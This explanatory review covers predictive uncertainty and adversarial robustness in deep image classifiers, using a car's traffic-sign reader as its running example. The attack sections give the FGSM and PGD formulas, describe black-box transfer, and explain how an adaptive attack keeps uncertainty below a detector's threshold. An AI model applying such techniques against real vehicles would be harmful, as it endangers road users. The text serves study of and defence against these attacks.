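# Predictive uncertainty and adversarial robustness in deep learning, and what has been studied for automated driving

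## What are predictive uncertainty and adversarial robustness?

A deep neural network is a layered mathematical function with adjustable parameters called weights. Training adjusts the weights on examples until the outputs match the answers people have supplied. Predictive uncertainty is a number or distribution expressing how uncertain the network's output is for a given input. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which the output stays correct when someone deliberately makes a small change to the input. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately. In July 2026, *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* still described selective classification, in which a model may decline to answer in doubtful cases, as rarely analysed systematically alongside adversarial robustness.

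A car camera that reads traffic signs can illustrate both predictive uncertainty and adversarial robustness. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 used windshield cameras for this purpose. In a simple version of the system, the camera takes a picture, software cuts out the sign, and a network assigns the cut-out to one class from a fixed list. The task is hard because light, weather and viewpoint all change how the same sign looks, as *Uncertainty-Aware Decomposed Hybrid Networks* (2025) notes in its work on a German benchmark of sign photographs.

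### What the output probabilities mean

The last layer of the network produces one score per class. A function named softmax turns the scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the list has only three classes and the scores are 5 for a 30 km/h limit, 2 for an 80 km/h limit and 1 for a stop sign. Softmax converts these scores to 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The system reports "30" and uses 93.6% as its confidence.

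Softmax only ensures that the numbers are positive and add up to one. A photograph of a billboard would also receive three probabilities, because the list has no entry for "none of these", and one of the three could be close to 100%. Networks also make confident mistakes on ordinary pictures. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show two test photographs that an image classifier mislabelled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83.14% certainty and the other as "stone wall" with 87.63%.

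Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a calibrated model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give this example in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, where they compared a five-layer network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer network on the same images. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They traced part of this overconfidence to training. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, raising its confidence further still reduces the training loss.

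Newer image models behave differently from those of 2017. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that recent designs tend to be underconfident on familiar data, meaning that they are right more often than their confidence implies. ConvNeXt, one of these designs, classified 86.2% of images correctly, with an average gap of 0.094 between confidence and accuracy. An older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly, with a gap of 0.038. A simple rescaling of ConvNeXt's outputs after training cut its gap to 0.016. But on severely corrupted images, the same kind of correction made calibration worse for EVA, another recent model. Tuning a sign reader's confidence on clear photographs may therefore not help in heavy snow.

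Calibration also describes a model's average behavior over many predictions. A perfectly calibrated model can misclassify a traffic sign with 99% confidence, as long as only about one in a hundred of its predictions at that confidence is wrong. Good calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that the prediction for any single image is correct, especially if an attacker chose the image.

### Why a model may be unsure

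The network can be equally uncertain about two photographs of signs for different reasons. One sign may be so far away that it covers only a handful of pixels, and a 3 looks the same as an 8. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. The other sign may be sharp but of a type that hardly occurs in the training set. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more training data could reduce it. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) sets out this distinction for vision tasks. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate it with a person who is equally unsure whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. The person can look up the word in a dictionary,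 but has no such way to find out how the coin will land.

*Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (2024) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a classifier trained on 1,000 photographs of ten types of German traffic sign. The paper computes bounds on the probability of each classification. The lower bound approached 50% for only one of the ten signs. With 10,000 training photographs, the uncertainty shrank considerably, although the bounds for one sign still gave reason not to rely on the classification.

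Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves call "reducible" a blurry word, since two classes that overlap in one set of measurements may separate with an additional measurement. A second camera might resolve the uncertainty about the distant sign when a million more pictures from the first would not. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) found that researchers use each term for several different mathematical quantities. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) gives an example in which learning has narrowed the candidates to two models that contradict each other. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if measured by the models' disagreement, but close to zero if measured by how many models remain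 plausible. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case of uncertainty that involves no noise and that no amount of data from normal operation would remove, but that one observation of a different kind would eliminate.

*Relationship between Uncertainty in DNNs and Adversarial Attacks* (Ogonna, Adeniran and Adeyemo, 2024) swaps the usual terms in its introduction, calling data uncertainty "epistemic" and model uncertainty "aleatoric", then gives the usual definitions a page later. Those definitions are still a workable shorthand if the reader checks which quantity a given experiment computed.

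In selective prediction, the designer sets an uncertainty threshold, and the model gives no answer when its uncertainty exceeds it. The sign reader might then keep the previous speed limit or ask the driver. Similarly, Guo and colleagues write that when an obstacle detection network is not confident, the car should rely more on its other sensors to decide whether to brake. A stricter threshold leaves fewer mistakes among the answered cases but more cases unanswered, so researchers usually score such a system over a range of thresholds. Selective prediction depends on how the model ranks its answers by confidence. A model whose confidences are all too high by the same amount is badly calibrated, but can still work well as a selective predictor if its mistakes have the lowest confidences.

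### Changing the input on purpose

Robustness means maintaining performance under difficult conditions. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corruption robustness from adversarial robustness. Corruption robustness concerns unintended changes such as rain, blur or transmission errors, while adversarial robustness concerns inputs that someone has crafted to cause failure.

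Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can cause more errors than much larger random noise. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial example", showed this with handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, left the digits hardly readable to people, but a network still classified about half of them correctly. Carefully chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. On photographs, changes too faint to notice made a well-known network label a range of different objects "ostrich".

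Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Most later work fixes the size of the change and asks how much damage it can do. Let $x$ be the image as a list of pixel values, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $\delta$ the change. The loss $L$ is the quantity that training reduces, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is 0.07 when that probability is 93.6% and about 3.1 when it is 4.7%. The attacker looks for

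$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The image $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if the network now gives a wrong answer.

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker may therefore alter every pixel, each by no more than $\varepsilon$. A common budget for small colour images is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. This measure only approximates whether two images look the same to a person. If the budget exceeds half the range, the attacker can turn any image a uniform grey, which no classifier could classify correctly. Small budgets also exclude changes such as a sticker on a stop sign, which alters only a few pixels but by large amounts.

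*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that such small changes matter because they add up. Suppose a purely linear model has $n$ input values, and the weights that separate two classes have an average size of $m$. If an attacker moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, the gap between the two class scores shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with $\varepsilon$ at 8/255 and $m$ at an assumed 0.05, the shift is about 4.8. That is enough to overturn the lead of 3 that the "30" had over the "80" in the earlier example. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out; if every weight has size 0.05, they typically shift the gap by about 0.09.

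### FGSM and PGD

Real networks are not linear, but over short distances many behave almost as if they were. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel value by the full budget in one step. On handwritten digits, with a large budget of 0.25, it caused one network to misclassify 89.4% of the images. The network's average confidence in these wrong answers was 97.6%, so the reported probabilities did not indicate that they were wrong.

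Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

After each step, $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel that exceeds the budget back to its limit. Because the procedure recomputes the gradient at each new position, it can follow bends in the loss that FGSM overshoots. It often starts at a random point within the budget, and a thorough attacker repeats it from several. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other attacks relying only on gradients would rarely do much better than this one.

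### Training against the attack

Adversarial training generates attacks while the network learns and teaches it the right answers to them. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\!\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation finds weights that keep the average loss low under attack. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of training images, the computer runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels. With seven PGD steps per image, each update takes roughly eight times as much computation as an update in ordinary training.

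Shortcuts in the inner step can leave a network vulnerable to other attacks. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at larger budgets, the network overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and showed no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered, as small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave the same answer to every image. Adversarial training can also reduce ordinary accuracy. On the image collection CIFAR-10, a network reached 95.2% with normal training but 87.3% with adversarial training. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) still describes this trade-off as persistent and lists several competing explanations for it.

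### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD both need the gradient, so they need access to the network. A white-box attacker has full access, including the weights, a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and a black-box attacker cannot see inside the network. A black-box attacker can build a substitute network and attack that instead. The resulting adversarial examples often transfer to the target network because separately trained networks tend to share mistakes.

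Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The results of Mądry and colleagues for their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, all at a budget of 8, show how far it depends on the attack:

| Attack | Network used to compute it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the target itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the target itself | 50.0% |
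| PGD, 20 steps | the target itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained without attacks | 86.0% |

Robust accuracy from a test of this kind is an upper bound, since a stronger attack may lower it. The last row alone, for example, would make this network look almost immune. Formal verification gives a lower bound by proving that no change within a budget can succeed, but so far only for much smaller budgets.

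The same caution applies even more to defences. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. For example, if the sign reader rejects images with high uncertainty, an adaptive attacker adds a term to the PGD objective to keep the uncertainty below the threshold while changing the label. For networks with random components, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Attacking Bayes* that the attacker should compute the loss of the average prediction over many random passes. They also warn that gradients can be zero or uninformative, in which case PGD fails even though adversarial examples exist. Many published defences failed against adaptive attacks, or against known attacks that were implemented carefully. Researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a standard suite of complementary attacks, and RobustBench, a public benchmark.

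An attack that works on one network may not work on a car. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published black-box attacks that hide signs from recognition on four commercial vehicle models. Some worked every time on a particular function, but 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute network and vehicle had no effect, a success rate of 6.67% compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One likely reason is that many of these cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attack that hides the sign has to succeed at every moment until the car has passed.

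### Four relations that are easy to confuse

The statement that uncertainty and adversarial vulnerability are "related" can mean at least four things, and each calls for a different experiment.

Uncertain inputs may be easier to attack. Researchers can test this by measuring the uncertainty on the clean image and then checking how easily an attack succeeds. The idea is plausible because an image that scores 51% for "30" and 49% for "80" seems to need only a small change to switch the prediction. Some methods already rely on it. For example, the method in *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025), which trains a network to read heart recordings, selects the most uncertain training samples in each round and generates adversarial examples only for those, on the assumption that they mark the vulnerable regions.

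A model's predictions may be more uncertain on attacked images than on untouched ones. Researchers test this by comparing the uncertainty on both. If it is clearly higher for attacked traffic signs, the car can use it to detect possible attacks.

Uncertainty-aware models may be harder to fool than ordinary ones. A Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of single values, might keep a higher robust accuracy than an ordinary network, even if nobody looks at its uncertainty estimates. Feng and colleagues describe a growing body of work that treats this inherent robustness as well known and builds on it.

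An attacker can also raise or lower the reported uncertainty without changing the predicted label. An under-confidence attack could make the sign reader repeatedly reject correct readings, while an over-confidence attack could make it accept a reading that it should have passed to the driver.

None of these claims implies another. A small perturbation may be enough to change the label of a borderline image, and continuing the attack may then raise the network's confidence in the wrong answer to 99%. An alarm may catch attacks that try only to change the label but miss those that also try to evade the alarm. Researchers sometimes conflate these claims. Ogonna and colleagues write that adversarial attacks increase a network's uncertainty, especially the epistemic part, but in their own example the reported confidence rose, from 71.2% for "dog" before the attack to 83.4% for "cat" after it.

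### The off-data intuition

The hope that uncertainty would expose an attack depends on an assumption about where adversarial examples lie. Nearly all the ways to fill in the 3,072 values of a small colour image look like static. Photographs of real things occupy a thin, curved region called the data manifold. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of very low probability that random sampling would almost never hit, although there is one close to nearly every image. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated this with a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative and errs only on rational ones. A randomly drawn real number is practically certain to be irrational, so random testing would almost never find an error,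 yet there are errors arbitrarily close to every number. Tanay and Griffin then asked what would lead a trained network to form such pockets, which the analogy does not explain. The explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which many small changes add up along one direction, does not need pockets.

If attacks do push images off the manifold, epistemic uncertainty should rise. Networks trained on the same sign photographs from different random starting weights learn to agree on ordinary signs, but nothing constrains them away from the training data, so they should extrapolate differently and disagree. This disagreement is a common measure of epistemic uncertainty. Feinman and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used this reasoning to build a detector that combined an estimate of an image's distance from the training data with the variation in a network's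 output when random units are switched off. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, gave a reason to prefer epistemic to total uncertainty for detection. A sloppy digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 has high total uncertainty even though no one has tampered with it, so a detector that reacts to total uncertainty would raise false alarms.

Early proponents also saw difficulties. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, noted that some attacks change the image so little that it stays near the manifold. Smith and Gal pointed out that an attack that drives the probability of one wrong class towards 100% also reduces the total uncertainty of the prediction. Under the standard measures, epistemic uncertainty can never exceed the total, so it has to fall too, whether or not the image is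 near the manifold.

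## How is predictive uncertainty measured?

To measure predictive uncertainty, a method first produces one or more predictions for the same input, and a formula then reduces them to a number. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that any method that yields several predictions can be combined with any formula that compares them. A finding about "the uncertainty of an ensemble" can therefore depend on the formula as much as on the ensemble.

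### Confidence and entropy from one pass

The cheapest method runs the network once on the image, which is one forward pass, and uses the softmax probabilities. Dong (2023), in *Generalized Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks*, lists three common ways to turn them into one number: the largest probability, the margin between the two largest, and the entropy

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

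Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For the sign reader's probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, the margin is about 89 percentage points and the entropy is 0.27 nats, out of a maximum of 1.10.

Temperature scaling is the usual correction for miscalibrated probabilities. It divides all the scores by one number, $T$, which the designer tunes on held-out data. With $T=2$, the sign reader's confidence falls from 93.6% to 73.6%, but the answer is still "30".

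Softmax probabilities can reflect aleatoric uncertainty, because a network trained on many ambiguous signs learns to split the probability among the possible classes. Epistemic uncertainty is harder to capture this way. Many other settings of the weights would fit the training data equally well, and the output of one network doesn't show how they would classify an unfamiliar sign.

### Bayesian neural networks

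A Bayesian neural network takes those other settings into account. It starts with a prior distribution over the weights $w$, and the training data $\mathcal{D}$ turn this into a posterior distribution $p(w\mid\mathcal{D})$, which favours settings that explain the data well. The prediction is an average over the posterior:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y\mid x,w_s)$$

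Computing this integral exactly is infeasible for a large network, so the software samples $S$ settings of the weights, runs one forward pass with each, and averages the predictions. The average reflects both kinds of uncertainty, and the differences between the predictions reflect the epistemic part.

Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually a separate Gaussian for each weight. Training adjusts the centre and width of each Gaussian to bring the simpler distribution as close as possible to the true posterior. Storing both values for every weight doubles the number of parameters. The method also tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, because the Gaussians settle around one good solution and miss very different solutions that fit the data just as well.

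Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior itself. The algorithm treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape that is low where the posterior probability is high. It gives the ball a random push, simulates its path using the gradient, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. After enough repetitions, the accepted points follow the true posterior. Each simulated step normally needs a gradient over the whole training set, so researchers mainly use the method as a reference for judging approximations that need less computation. Gillis and Trappenberg report that such approximations often differ substantially from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. A car using these samples would have to store a complete set of weights for each sample and run the network once with each set.

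### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Software normally turns dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The sign reader would process the same photograph perhaps 20 times, with different units off each time. The average of the 20 softmax outputs is the prediction, and their spread indicates epistemic uncertainty. Mathematically, this is a crude form of variational inference.

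Twenty passes is typical, and *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026), for example, uses that number in its experiments. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a paper on outlining structures in medical images, found little benefit beyond 20 to 30 passes.

Monte Carlo dropout is popular because it needs only one ordinary network with dropout layers. But the designer chooses the share of units to switch off, and a larger share makes the passes differ more even with the same training data. The thinned networks also share most of their weights and tend to give similar answers. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) warns that the method often underestimates epistemic uncertainty for this kind of reason.

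### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several separately trained networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommended using five. Each network starts from different random weights and goes through the same training data in a different order. Giving each network its own random resample of the data made the results worse, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The method also includes optional training on FGSM adversarial examples, perturbed by up to 1% of the input range, to smooth the predictions around each training image.

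The common explanation for the strong results of ensembles is that separately trained networks usually reach quite different solutions, while variational inference and dropout explore the area around a single solution.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, examined what the disagreement between the networks represents. A network's answer depends partly on the randomness of training and partly on which examples are in the training set, but an ensemble varies only the training randomness. They measured both parts by training further ensembles on reweighted versions of four datasets. The part due to the choice of data was on average between 0.21 and 0.55 times as large as the part due to training randomness, so the ensemble left out the smaller part. Their proof that the two parts together approximate the Bayesian quantity assumes that some setting of the weights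 describes the data correctly, which they concede is doubtful for deep networks.

### Splitting the total entropy

Suppose a method yields $M$ predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$ for one image, with average $\bar p$. The entropy of the average splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{expected entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(y;w\mid x,\mathcal{D})}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

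The expected entropy is high when the individual predictions are undecided, and researchers use it to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. They estimate epistemic uncertainty with mutual information, which is high when the individual predictions contradict each other. The term comes from information theory, and here it means how much one would learn about the weights from knowing the correct label.

Consider four passes over a sign that could be a "30" or an "80":

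| Probabilities for "30" and "80" in the four passes | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Two (0.95, 0.05), two (0.05, 0.95) | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| Two (0.6, 0.4), two (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

The average is (0.5, 0.5) in every row, so the total entropy is the same (the figures in the middle row do not quite add up because of rounding). When all four passes give (0.5, 0.5), the sign is ambiguous under each set of weights. When two passes give almost all the probability to "30" and two give it to "80", the prediction depends heavily on the weights, as might happen with an unfamiliar type of sign. The last row shows a known weakness of mutual information. The passes are again split between the two answers, but the mutual information is close to zero because each pass gives its answer only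 a slightly higher probability than the other.

It is unclear how well the split works on real images. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) computed both parts for twelve methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For every method, the two estimates ranked the images in much the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78 (1 means identical order). The paper concluded that the formulas fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

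Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, objected that the true quantities may also be correlated, since a network may err mostly on ambiguous images. They used a dataset with about fifty human labels per image to estimate the true label probabilities and found a correlation of 0.87 between the true quantities. A high correlation between a method's estimates therefore doesn't prove that the method has failed. But on two datasets where the true quantities clearly differed, using both of a method's estimates brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible result than using one. If a study reports that an attack raised "epistemic" uncertainty, the total uncertainty may well have risen in the same way.

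### Variance for a steering angle

A network that outputs a steering angle has no softmax probabilities. In its ordinary form, it gives one number and no uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave the network a second output, so that it predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and trained it with the loss

$$L = \frac{\ln \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $y$ is the angle that the human driver chose. A large variance reduces the penalty for an error but adds a penalty of its own, so the loss is lowest when the variance matches the typical squared error on similar images. On a wide road, where drivers choose slightly different angles, the network learns to output a larger variance. This learned variance needs one pass and captures only aleatoric uncertainty. It has a side effect in training: a large $\sigma^2$ also weakens the correction to $\mu$, so the network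 may improve least on the images it fits worst.

Several networks, or several dropout passes, add the epistemic part:

$$\underbrace{\sigma^2_{\text{total}}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{data variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{model variance}}$$

Suppose four networks give angles of 2°, 3°, 3° and 4°, each with a variance of 1.5 square degrees. The mean angle is 3°. The data variance is 1.5 and the model variance is 0.5, which gives a total of 2.0, or a standard deviation of about 1.4°.

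The mean and variance can hide what the individual networks predict. If two networks predict steering 5° to the left of an obstacle and two predict 5° to the right, the mean is 0°, straight at the obstacle, although no network predicted that. The model variance of 25 indicates a problem, but this helps only if the car uses it.

The same calculation works for a predicted path. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) makes several predictions of vehicle movements, using either dropout or an ensemble, and computes the spread of the predicted positions at each future moment.

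### Evidential networks

An evidential network is trained to output a distribution over possible predictions in one pass. For classification, it outputs one positive number per class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities. If it outputs 1 for "30" and 1 for "80", every split of the probability between the two classes is equally plausible. Outputs of 100 and 100 give the same average, 50% each, but concentrate the distribution tightly around it. The sum of the numbers indicates how much evidence supports the prediction, and a low sum indicates epistemic uncertainty.

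Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extended the idea to continuous outputs such as angles. Their network has four outputs for each quantity, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, from which they compute

$$\text{prediction} = \gamma, \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

If $\gamma$ is 3° and the other three outputs are all 3, the aleatoric variance is 1.5 and the epistemic variance is 0.5, the same values as in the ensemble of four networks. The training loss has one term that rewards a good fit and another, $|y-\gamma|(2\nu+\alpha)$, that penalises high evidence for a wrong prediction. On nine small benchmarks, a prediction took 0.8 to 1.2 milliseconds, compared with 2.9 to 3.8 milliseconds for dropout and ensembles that ran five samples in parallel.

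An evidential network is fast, but it never compares different models, so its epistemic uncertainty is a learned output like any other and can be wrong for the same reasons. Gillis and Trappenberg note that basic evidential classifiers tend to be overconfident on inputs far from the training data. The estimates also depend on how heavily the designer weights the penalty term. The network of Amini and colleagues is overconfident without this term, and its uncertainty becomes too large when the weight is too high.

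### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns the output of any model into a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In a simple version for the sign reader, the designer collects labelled photographs that the network was not trained on and gives each one a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The designer then finds the value $q$ that about 90% of these scores do not exceed, with a small correction for the number of photographs. For a new photograph, the set includes every class with a probability of at least $1-q$. If $q$ is 0.96, the probabilities 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7% give the set "30 or 80". A larger set means more uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Once the model has run, the procedure takes almost no further computation.

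The guarantee needs no assumptions about the network, but it requires the new photographs to be interchangeable with the ones used for calibration. A change of season, a different camera or an attack can break this condition. The guarantee also holds only on average over all photographs. The sets could contain the right answer for 92% of photographs of common signs and 50% of photographs of a rare sign, and still meet the 90% target overall.

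Online versions keep adjusting the threshold as conditions change, but this requires checking whether past sets contained the right answer. *ELLIPSE* (2026), a method for planning a robot's next waypoints, avoids online versions because someone would have to supply the correct future waypoints while the robot is in use.

### What the methods cost at driving speed

A camera that takes 30 images per second leaves about 33 milliseconds for each. The table assumes that one pass takes 10 milliseconds and that the passes run one after another:

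| Method | Uncertainty it captures | Training cost compared with one network | Passes per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence or entropy | total, no split | 1× | 1 | 10 ms |
| Learned variance (regression) | aleatoric | about 1× | 1 | 10 ms |
| Evidential network | both | about 1× | 1 | 10 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | both | 1× | 20 | 200 ms |
| Bayesian network, variational | both | about 2× | 20 | 200 ms |
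| Bayesian network, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | both | very high | 20 stored samples | 200 ms |
| Deep ensemble of five | both | 5× | 5 | 50 ms |
| Conformal set around one network | total, no split | 1×, plus calibration data | 1 | just over 10 ms |

Under these assumptions, none of the sampling methods can process images as fast as the camera produces them. *GroupEnsemble* (2026), a paper on object detection, likewise says such methods are often too slow for automated driving. The passes can run in parallel, but the car then needs more computing hardware, power and memory. The car could also compute the uncertainty for only some images, but it might then miss a brief attack.

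Researchers have looked for substitutes that need less computation. Some apply dropout only in the last layer, so that the computationally intensive earlier layers run once. This improves on plain softmax but recovers only part of the benefit of full dropout. BatchEnsemble shares most weights between the members of an ensemble, but Gillis and Trappenberg cite evidence that the members become nearly identical and behave like one network. Other methods, such as Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), run a single network and measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images.

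### Scoring the estimates

Photographs don't come labeled with the correct uncertainty, so researchers test whether the estimates are useful. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that includes 26 scores for this. Three scores recur in the research on adversarial attacks.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. The researcher sorts the $n$ test predictions into bins by confidence and computes

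$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 95% and 54 of them are correct, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 70% and 30 are correct. Both gaps are 5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.05. The result depends on how the researcher draws the bins. A low ECE also doesn't make the confidences informative. A model that reports 80% for every image and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is no help in finding the mistakes.

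A risk-coverage curve evaluates selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer when its uncertainty is too high. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and risk is the average loss on those inputs, often the error rate. If 10 of 100 predictions are wrong and those 10 have the highest uncertainty, the risk falls from 10% at full coverage to zero at 90% coverage. If the uncertainty is unrelated to the mistakes, the risk stays at about 10% however many inputs the model declines. The area under the curve summarises the risk at all coverage levels in one number, and lower is better. A more accurate model gets a smaller area even if its uncertainty estimates are no better, so Paplhám and colleagues rescale the area to 0 for the best possible ordering of the same predictions and 1 for a random one.

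The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well an uncertainty score separates two groups, such as wrong and correct predictions, or attacked and untouched images. It equals the probability that a random member of the group to be detected has higher uncertainty than a random member of the other group. A value of 0.5 means the score does no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

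Even an excellent AUROC can be inadequate for a car. If the scores of attacked and untouched images follow normal distributions of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can catch 95% of attacked images while wrongly flagging 5% of untouched ones. At 30 images per second, that is about 90 false alarms per minute.

### How the methods compare on ordinary data

Deep ensembles have long been the standard for other methods to match. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that ensembles still lead in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs. They add that the advantage shrinks once the individual networks are well calibrated, and that every method should get the same amount of computation for a fair comparison.

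The benchmark in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, November 2026) shows that the advantage of other methods over a single ordinary network depends on the task. It tested a range of methods on ImageNet with the same type of network. The ordinary network was highly competitive in selective prediction, but deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at detecting images unlike the training data, such as close-ups of textures. Evidential methods did worse than the ordinary network in selective prediction and were among the worst at detection.

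Mucsányi and colleagues had found a more favourable result for evidential methods on one measure. The evidential networks' uncertainty estimates separated right from wrong answers considerably better than those of other methods, most of which had an AUROC within 0.014 of the ordinary network's. But the evidential networks were also less accurate, and their advantage disappeared when methods were compared at similar accuracy. Temperature scaling separated right from wrong answers no better than the ordinary network did, but it greatly reduced the calibration error.

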